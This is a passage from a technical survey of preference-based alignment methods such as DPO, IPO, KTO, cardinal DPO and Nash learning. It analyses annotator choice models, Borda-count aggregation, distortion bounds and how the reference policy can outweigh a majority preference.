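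A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. Suppose two responses are equally likely under both μ and the reference policy, and everyone prefers the first. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and IPO's optimal policy produces the preferred response with probability σ(0.5/β). That is 99% with β = 0.1, 62% with β = 1 and 51% with β = 10. DPO gives 100% in all three cases.

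IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss for one pair is

( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )².

The value 1/(2β) comes from counting each pair in both orders. With the winner first, the target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/β, and with the loser first it is 0. The total squared error is lowest at the midpoint, 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the midpoint is 5, which training reaches once it has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148. DPO has no such stopping point when the labels all agree. If there are only two responses, annotators judge them repeatedly, and a share p prefer the first, the best value becomes (2p − 1)/(2β).

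Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems without a language model. In one dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO drove the probability of A to 100% for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when β was large.

Their comparison of four responses is less convincing. They report that with β = 0.1, IPO favours a response that never loses on average to any other, while DPO favours one that wins 99% of the time against one rival but loses more often than it wins against the other two. However, if annotators compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by their average win rate. With the uniform reference policy used here, the exact DPO optimum should therefore favour the same response as IPO, although the two methods differ in how far they push the policy. The reported difference in which response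 they favour may come from how they sampled or trained.

IPO also leaves some of DPO's problems unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can still drift far from their reference values. IPO's fixed target can also be too small to overturn the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that if the reference policy favours the losing response strongly enough (by more than 148 to 1 when β = 0.1), that response remains more probable even when the IPO loss is zero.

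*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the argument about unbounded rewards and adds that IPO has the advantage of allowing for cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No Bradley-Terry reward can represent these. But IPO doesn't recover strength of preference any better than DPO does. In the medicine and spelling example, the gap in win rate is 0.23 for medicine and 0.38 for spelling, so spelling still looks more important. A win rate counts a narrow win and a vital one equally. IPO doesn't need to assume that frequencies measure utility, because its goal is frequency itself.

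### What annotators judge when they compare

Even if the noise is constant, people may base their choices on something other than reward. When annotators watch short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual model assumes that they compare the rewards earned during each clip, the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues propose that they instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones.

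Partial return and regret can rank clips differently. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Regret also handles the gamble described earlier, because annotators who judge by regret prefer taking it if that is the right decision, even when the agent happens to lose. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices identify the set of optimal policies even without noise. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal decisions, which is doubtful for subjects they don't know well.

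Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving the van and then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Regret is the better model here, but much of what people chose remains unexplained. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, although both models did so every time with large ones.

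The two models make the same predictions when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

In a longer conversation, judging by partial return and judging by regret can lead to different preferences. Suppose an assistant responds to the wool question by asking whether the jumper is machine-washable. The question doesn't help with the stain, but it may lead to a better answer on the next turn. An annotator who judges by partial return marks it down, while one who judges by regret may prefer it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that chatbot developers usually pick each reply for its own score, without adding the scores of later turns. This is short-sighted if the scores measure immediate reward,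 but correct if annotators have already allowed for what comes next. In that case, the fitted gap measures how much a reply improves the prospects of the whole conversation rather than how good it is in isolation.

### Impossibility results for choices alone

Whitfill and Slocum proved that knowing only which response wins each comparison is not always enough to find the best available policy. Two conditions limit how far this counts against DPO. First, the labels have no noise. Each is 1 if the developer prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, so repeating a comparison adds no information, whereas under Bradley-Terry it does. Second, the theorem depends on restricting which policies are available. The proof allows only two, each better on a different prompt. If a third policy gave the better answer on both prompts, the winners alone would be enough to find it.

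Whitfill and Slocum also argue that, in practice, noise in people's choices can't reveal how strong their preferences are. Their best argument is that almost everyone picks the better answer both when the other has an obvious spelling mistake and when it gives dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies can't show that the medical error is far worse. They add that most datasets compare each pair only once, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. A neural network can partly overcome this limitation by pooling data from similar pairs.

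In their third argument, Whitfill and Slocum take the amounts that annotators said they would pay for better answers as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because these amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. However, the distribution of these amounts doesn't test Bradley-Terry. The model's logistic curve describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, and places no restriction on how the true gaps vary from one pair to another.

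*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a broader result. It treats post-training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to apply to each prompt. There are far more prompts than strategies or internal representations, so the model can't tailor its approach to every prompt. The paper proves that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some utility function for which even unlimited, noiseless comparisons lead to a policy whose utility is lower than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much utility a typical model loses.

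Zhao and colleagues also show that noise helps only if it has the right form. Suppose people choose response 1 with probability u1/(u1 + u2). This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the logarithm of utility, so choice frequencies determine the ratios of utilities but not their differences. Answers worth 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90% share, and so do answers worth 0.009 and 0.001, although the first gap is a hundred times as large. With this noise, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. It is larger than in the noiseless result because they allow some prompts to have much more utility at stake than others. A developer can't tell from the choices alone which form of noise is correct, because the fitted r can be interpreted either as utility or as its logarithm.

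Zhao and colleagues suggest that this problem particularly affects reasoning. A model that checks and revises its work is slower on easy problems but avoids serious mistakes on hard ones, so it might lose most comparisons narrowly and win a few by a wide margin. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. The harm comes from giving these small preferences as much weight as the rare cases in which backtracking prevents an error.

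### Asking people for the strength

Zhao and colleagues propose telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is much better. This removes the trivial wins, but works only for tasks where a coarse measure of success is enough. They also propose adding some numerical ratings to the comparisons. They cite a theorem from voting theory under which the number of ratings needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the original theorem this number is per voter, which here means per prompt, so the total could still be large.

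Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to pick the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. They reported that stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response.

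Cardinal DPO (CDPO) uses these amounts directly. If w is the stated payment for moving from y to y′, its loss is

( β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − w )².

CDPO's loss resembles IPO's, but its target gap depends on the stakes. In units of implied reward, the target is w, whereas IPO uses one half for every pair.

The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which whole policy they preferred. Each method had to choose how much weight to give each policy. In 401 cases, CDPO put more weight on the preferred policy 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with both counted as right when the annotator was indifferent. The difference is statistically significant. But Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several designs and expanded the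 one with promising results, which makes a favourable result more likely. The test also shows only that people's stated payments agree with their overall choices, not that the payments measure utility.

A simulation applied the methods to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using an existing reward model to provide the "true" utilities. CDPO learned from the exact differences in reward, and DPO only from which response scored higher. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much knowing the strength of preferences could help under ideal conditions. CDPO was trained on the same rewards used to score it, with no human error, while DPO's labels contained no noise from which to infer strength.

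The final experiment used the human payments to train the same kind of model.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is consistent with CDPO giving up small improvements in style for larger ones in substance. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but this is about two extra wins per hundred prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results, and the held-out accuracies varied greatly with β. With β = 0.25, both methods favoured the preferred response only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. With β = 0.01, CDPO reached 65% and DPO 50%.

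These experiments also do not show that the payments caused the whole improvement. Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO only with DPO. CDPO uses the size of the payment, but it also differs from DPO in setting a finite target for each pair. Training with the same squared loss but an identical target for every pair, as IPO does, would separate the two effects.

The stated payments are an imperfect measure of utility. No money changed hands, and people may overstate what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum reply that earlier research found no major difference between stated and real payments, but that research mostly concerned more familiar goods than chatbot answers. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators agreed only about 67% of the time. Some gave their ratings in dollars and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds.

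Money is a common scale only if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. Whitfill and Slocum assume this. A dollar can still be worth more to a poor annotator than to a rich one, so they divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This puts the numbers on the same scale but also removes any real difference in how much the annotators care. The annotators were also not the users, so an annotator who doesn't take a medicine has to imagine what a correct answer about it would be worth to someone who does.

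## One reward function fitted to many people

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, and DPO and RLHF fit one reward function to all of them. That function can fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences, as in the earlier example of ten annotators, but this depends on how reliably people choose.

Suppose 60% of people value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. On average A is worth 0.36 and B is worth 0.70, so B is much better for the group as a whole. If everyone follows Bradley-Terry with the same choice sharpness κ, A wins a share

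0.6 × σ(0.1κ) + 0.4 × σ(−κ)

of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of this share.

| κ | First group picks A | Second group picks A | A's pooled share | Fitted gap, A minus B | κ × gap in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 38% | 46% | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% | −0.51 | −1.70 |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | +0.39 | −17.00 |

The fit favours B when κ is below about 16 and A when it is higher. Noise helps because people make more mistakes when their preferences are weak. With κ = 5, the first group's choices nearly cancel out, and the second group's strong preference decides the result. With κ = 50, both groups choose almost without error, so the fit favours the option that more people prefer.

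Even with κ = 5, the fit greatly understates B's lead. The fitted lead is accurate only when κ is so small that the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of people's utility gaps. Averaging choice probabilities is then nearly the same as averaging utilities.

### A mixture of logistic choices

A single reward gap can match any pooled share between two responses, but with three or more responses, usually no reward function matches every pairwise share. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 9 to 1. Pooled choices can break this rule even if every individual's choices follow it.

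Suppose half the annotators know about wool and assign rewards of 6 to cold water, 3 to the dry cleaner and 0 to bleach. The other half pick at random. Cold water then beats the dry cleaner 73% of the time, and the dry cleaner beats bleach equally often. To fit both rates, a Bradley-Terry model would need cold water to beat bleach 88% of the time. The actual rate is 75%, and it can't be higher because the annotators who guess split evenly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

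The best fit is therefore a compromise. If annotators compare every pair equally often, it puts cold water's reward 0.71 above the dry cleaner's, and the dry cleaner's 0.71 above bleach's. This predicts that cold water beats the dry cleaner in 67% of comparisons, the dry cleaner beats bleach in 67%, and cold water beats bleach in 81%. The actual shares are 73%, 73% and 75%. All three predictions are wrong, but cold water's average win rate is 74% in both the data and the model.

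That agreement holds for every response at the optimum. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the fitted reward r̂(a) to zero gives

Σ_c σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = Σ_c p(a beats c).

Both sums run over all responses, and comparing a with itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side is an increasing function of a's fitted reward, and this function is the same for every response. A response with a higher total on the right must therefore have a higher fitted reward, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rate.

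Voting theorists call this average the *Borda count*, after an eighteenth-century rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for reward models, including those trained with a penalty on large rewards. Shirali and colleagues extend it to DPO, whose implied reward ranks responses in the same order.

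### How the Borda count treats strong preferences

If people choose without error, the Borda count depends only on how many of the other responses each person likes less, not on how much less they like them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. The fitted reward function therefore favours answers that leave the grant out, although mentioning it would help poorer students a great deal and barely inconvenience the others.

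The Borda count can differ from majority rule, however. If we return to A and B with κ = 50 and add a response C that the first group values at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, A still beats each of the others about 60% of the time. But B beats C almost every time, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. The fit now favours B, which also has the highest average utility. C is nobody's favourite, but comparisons with it show that the first group ranks B second while the second group ranks A last.

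This improvement depends on how often C appears in the data. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, in which A and B are equally common. The Borda count then weights each rival by its frequency, and the fit favours B only if C makes up more than about 19% of the draws. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. More data can't fix this, because the optimum has changed. Adding near-copies of C would have the same effect as drawing C more often, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such "clone effects" among the known weaknesses of Borda-like rules.

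Shirali and colleagues also show that the fit can favour an answer that few people value highly. One third of users give long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0. Another third give them 0, 1 and 4, and the rest give them 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, yet the fit ranks medium first. But medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the three fitted rewards are almost equal. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three lengths equally often, DPO would produce a policy that writes medium summaries 36% of the time. That policy's average reward would be about 9% below that of a policy trained on the true averages.

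They also used real data from a Pew survey of 5,101 Americans on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the next answer up the scale had the highest Borda count, and a moderate change in the sampling distribution changed the Borda winner. The demonstration is limited because they picked the question for this purpose, and a survey answer about one's own plans isn't something that other people value more or less.

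Borda counts also give people an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the first group in the example with C pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who know how training works have the same incentive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity or the criterion they apply. In a dataset published by Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the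 safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of possible utilities for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of this spread reduced the 25% figure to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

The fit can still rank responses by average utility when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. These conditions are plausible for random carelessness but not for the Pell Grant example, where opinions differ much more about one response than about the others.

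### Distortion

Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural target for a single policy. Comparisons don't fix the level of anyone's rewards, so a ranking that combines those rewards shouldn't depend on that level. Weighted averages meet this condition. Using the minimum would protect whoever is worst off, but the ranking would then depend on the level of each person's rewards, as it does when the minimum is taken over several reward models.

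Pooled choices don't always identify average utility, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic learning method will get the ranking wrong for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

How much average utility could this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a concept from voting theory. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows Bradley-Terry with the same κ. The *distortion* of a training method is the ratio

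(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the policy that the method learns),

for the worst possible population and an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With only A and B and κ = 50, the fit picks A, and the ratio for that population is 0.70/0.36 = 1.94.

If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

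(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)).

This is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 25 for κ = 50. The proof constructs a population whose choices carry no information. For example, when κ = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority rejects it slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so in every comparison each response is chosen with probability 1/2.

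The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, and each of the others has 0.0098. With many responses, a method whose only data are coin tosses will almost certainly miss the special one, which reduces average utility by a factor of 2.53. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a member of the minority, who cares 100 times as much as a member of the majority, moves the pooled share only 39 times as far.

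Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle reveal the minority, because its members' choices are correlated. But the bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other.

Gölz and colleagues give an example in which a person picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two. In that case, κ ≈ 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

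### Worst cases for RLHF and DPO

The table shows how distortion grows when κ is large. It includes Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative described below. RLHF and DPO share a column because both fit the same reward. The "KL limit" caps how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this cap is equivalent to the usual penalty.

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
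|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | Between about κ and κ²/4 | About κ/2 |
| KL limit, responses drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with κ | About κ/2 |
| KL limit, responses drawn as dependent pairs | No upper bound | About κ/2 |

An example with κ = 10 shows how exponential losses arise. About one person in 2,200 values response b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Nearly all comparisons in the data involve c, which almost always wins. But b beats c about 5 times in 10,000, because of the few people who value b, while a beats c only about 3.5 times in 10,000. The fit therefore ranks b above a, although 73% of people would pick a over b if asked.

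This matters only if the policy can't choose c. Suppose the reference policy almost never writes c, so the KL limit keeps the policy from choosing it. RLHF and DPO then choose b, whose average utility is about 220 times lower than a's.

The example requires responses a and b to each make up less than about 0.03% of the training responses, yet together account for nearly everything the reference policy writes. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this extreme mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before the policy is trained. In a representative case, this method's distortion is roughly κ × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the training data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions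 match, the distortion is of order κ, the same order as the best possible bound.

This is good news for developers who collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. It applies less to DPO on a fixed dataset of other models' responses, like the one for Apertus 1.5, because the mismatch may be large and DPO has no separate reward to clip.

The last row of the table concerns data in which the choice of one response affects the choice of its rival. The link to the Borda count then no longer holds, because different responses face different mixes of rivals. A mediocre response compared mostly with terrible ones can get a higher fitted reward than a good response compared mostly with excellent ones. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which also fits a single Bradley-Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models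 more often.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) estimates how often people prefer one response to another, instead of fitting a reward function that scores each response. It then sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy, and both policies answer the same prompt. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its policy's answer minus the share who prefer its opponent's. The method returns a policy from a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching policies.

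Since the two players are in the same position, each has an expected payoff of zero at equilibrium, so no allowed policy can beat the Nash policy more than half the time on average. Without a KL limit, choosing the Nash policy is the same as using a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The Nash policy may be a mixture of responses. In the paper's example, three equally large groups each have a different favourite, and the Nash policy gives each favourite a third of the probability. These proportions change smoothly as one group grows. Maximising a fitted reward would pick a single response.

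The proof that this method reaches the best possible distortion is short. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy, and let ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ. For any two policies, Gölz and colleagues show that

(share of people who prefer π's answer to π′'s) − 1/2 ≤ κ [U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π′)].

The number 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, and ℓ is the average slope from there to the largest possible gap. Because the curve flattens away from the centre, a person who gains from π adds at most 1/4 to its share per unit gained, and a person who loses subtracts at least ℓ per unit lost.

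Now let π be the Nash policy and π′ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side can't be negative, because no allowed policy beats the Nash policy. So U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound from the coin-toss example. The proof for the Borda count uses the same inequality twice, so its upper bound is the square.

Nash learning can do worse than RLHF and DPO for some populations, despite its better worst case. In the example with A, B and C and κ = 50, A beats both rivals about 60% of the time, so the Nash policy always answers with A and has an average utility of 0.36. If the three responses are equally common in the data, RLHF and DPO without a KL limit pick B, which has an average utility of 0.70. Nash learning is also harder to train, because it requires solving a game instead of minimising one loss on a fixed dataset.

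### Tests and remedies

There is little evidence on how large these losses are in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They compared Nash learning with their own version, which can serve different mixtures to different groups, such as people with children or coffee experts. The simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which κ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee.

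For the group each method served worst, the distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with the group-based method. In a second study, where a language model playing sixteen personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, the distortions were 1.36 and 1.07.

All these numbers are far below the theoretical worst cases, but the coffee test was mild because a KL limit kept every policy fairly close to serving the coffees at random. Random serving itself had a worst-group distortion of only 1.12. Nash learning did worse than that for its worst-served group, although it raised the whole population's average utility. Neither study tested RLHF or DPO.

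Brodkey and colleagues also prove that distortion within a group approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it. In the original example, giving A to the first group and B to the second would raise average utility from 0.70 to 0.76. The developer can do this only if it knows which group a user belongs to, and it isn't always desirable, because people who disagree about a fact shouldn't each get the answer they like.

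A developer who needs one policy for everyone can instead collect more information about the annotators. DPO's usual derivation assumes that the average of people's choice probabilities equals the choice probability at their average reward gap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting error as a variance term reflecting the spread of preferences. A second comparison by the same annotator gives some information about this spread, and Shirali and colleagues use it to approximately correct DPO's loss.

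They also study the case where every type of user labels every pair. Training with a DPO-style loss can then find the policy with the best average reward, but only by using just the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind that also uses the other pairs is guaranteed to find that policy. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

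### Scales and aims other than the average

Distortion depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, even though the best policy doesn't. If everyone in the two-response example valued both A and B at 1 more, B would still lead by 0.34, but the ratio would fall from 1.94 to 1.25. A prompt-specific shift can therefore change distortion, so distortion is meaningful only if zero utility has a definite meaning, for example that the response is worthless to the person who reads it.

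The theory also assumes everyone has the same κ. If the first group chose with κ = 50 and the second with κ = 5, A would win 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward would be higher for A. People who answer more decisively influence the fit more, whether or not they care more.

Maximising the average gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. This helps low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in other cases. Someone who cares about majorities would instead object that the Borda count can reject a response that most people prefer to every rival, as it did with A when C was available.

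*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. In that case, a response that wins all its recorded comparisons has a perfect Borda count, but the "majority" on each pair may be just one person. The paper also cites a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that it follows majorities more generally.

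A reward model can even violate unanimity by ranking a response below one that every annotator likes less. An unrestricted fit avoids this, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher average win rate and is therefore ranked higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues that the best Bradley-Terry fit may violate unanimity when the reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of their features. Such a model can't adjust one response's reward without affecting others.

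## When the optimal policy favours the less preferred answer

Even if every annotator chooses according to the same Bradley-Terry reward, the data are unlimited and training finds the exact optimum, the resulting policy can still favour the answer that most people like less. DPO's optimum maximises average reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy, so a reference policy that strongly favours one answer can outweigh people's preference for another.

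### How the reference policy can outweigh a majority

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, which explains how to blot the wine with cold water, and 40% prefer answer B, which recommends the dry cleaner. Let p be the majority's share and u the implied reward of A minus that of B. The expected loss is lowest where σ(u) = p, or u = log[p/(1 − p)]. Since u is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, this gives the same odds formula as before:

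π(A|x)/π(B|x) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β) × π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x).

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write B as A, the trained policy is still about 1.7 times as likely to write B as A. If these are the only two possible answers, training raises the probability of A from 1% to 37%. Yet the implied reward of A is 0.41 higher than that of B, which matches the 60% preference for A.

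This policy is the best one under the penalised objective. It raises the average reward by 0.14 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.10. Always writing A would raise the average reward by 0.40 but incur a KL penalty of 0.46, which is worse than not training at all.

The table shows how strongly the reference policy can favour B before the optimal policy favours it too.

| Share who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
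|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10^19 to 1 |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference odds as the prior odds and the annotators' odds, raised to the power 1/β, as the likelihood ratio. Deferring to the reference policy makes sense if the policy gives an answer a low probability because of a fault that annotators overlooked. But its probabilities also depend on length and phrasing. If each token in a 100-token answer is 4.5% less probable, the whole answer is 100 times less probable.

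### Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper

Ethayarajh and colleagues present this result as Theorem 4.3 and use it to argue that KTO handles contradictory feedback better in the worst case. Under the same theorem, the optimal KTO policy always produces the majority's answer if λ_D = λ_U.

This claim about KTO is too strong. With both weights equal to 1, the KTO loss on this pair is

1 − (2p − 1)[σ(u_A) − σ(u_B)],

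where u_A and u_B are β times each answer's log-ratio ℓ minus the reference point z0. The proof observes that the loss falls as u_A rises and u_B falls, and concludes that the best policy writes only A. However, the two can't move independently, because z0 is the policy's own KL divergence. If the policy writes only A, then z0 equals A's log-ratio, so u_A is zero and σ(u_A) is only 0.5.

Suppose p = 0.6, β = 0.1 and the reference policy favours B by a factor of e^100. Always writing A gives a KTO loss of 0.90, while writing each answer half the time gives 0.80. The optimal KTO policy therefore doesn't always write the majority's answer. But KTO treats z0 as a constant when it computes gradients, so each update still makes A more likely and B less likely.

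Following the majority isn't always desirable either. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's way of resolving contradictions conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off.

### The dispute over conditional equivalence

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability on every pair. Write δ for the log of a policy's odds in favour of the preferred response, and Δr for the reward gap. Their equation for the optimum is

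δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

so their condition is that δ_ref must be greater than −Δr/β.

The "only if" part doesn't hold for the population optimum (the optimum with unlimited Bradley-Terry data). The paper's equation rearranges to β(δ* − δ_ref) = Δr, so the optimal policy predicts the Bradley-Terry probability whatever the sign of δ*. In the example, δ_ref is −4.61, Δr is 0.41 and δ* is −0.55. The condition fails, but β(δ* − δ_ref) is still 0.41 and the predicted share is 60%. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, which favours the minority's answer.

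Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds "regardless of the sign", and say they instead need the condition for the two objectives to be equivalent. To prove this, they take the RLHF-optimal policy, raise the probability of the preferred response on a pair that violates the condition, and show that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation includes only the labels that favour this response. Increasing u from 0.41 to 1 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.51 to 0.31, but raises it from 0.92 to 1.31 on the 40% of labels that favour the other response. The average loss rises from 0.67 to 0.71, so the RLHF-optimal policy was already the best one.

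The proof works if each pair has a single label, because the loss then keeps falling as the gap widens. Having one label per pair is common in practice, but it is unrelated to the theorem's condition. The same argument would show that the RLHF-optimal policy fails to minimise the DPO loss even when the reference policy already favours the preferred response. The proof of the "if" direction relies on labels in Bradley-Terry proportions, so the two halves of the theorem make different assumptions about the data. A reward model fitted to the same single labels would also have an unbounded gap, so the comparison with RLHF has to use the same data for both methods.

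Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also favour the rejected response, but call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. With Bradley-Terry data, DPO makes exactly the same trade-off. They more usefully warn that one can't tell from the DPO loss when this has happened.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a low loss guarantees near-maximum *contextual preference accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy. This accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore means a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points. In the example, the trained policy counts as successful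 by this measure because it has raised the odds of A from 1:100 to about 1:1.7, although B is still more likely.

### When training slows down too early

Yang and colleagues raise a separate objection about how DPO reaches its optimum. They argue that a policy can get stuck after it has improved on the reference policy but before the preferred response becomes the more likely one. The weight on the gradient shrinks as the policy improves on the reference policy, even while δ is still negative.

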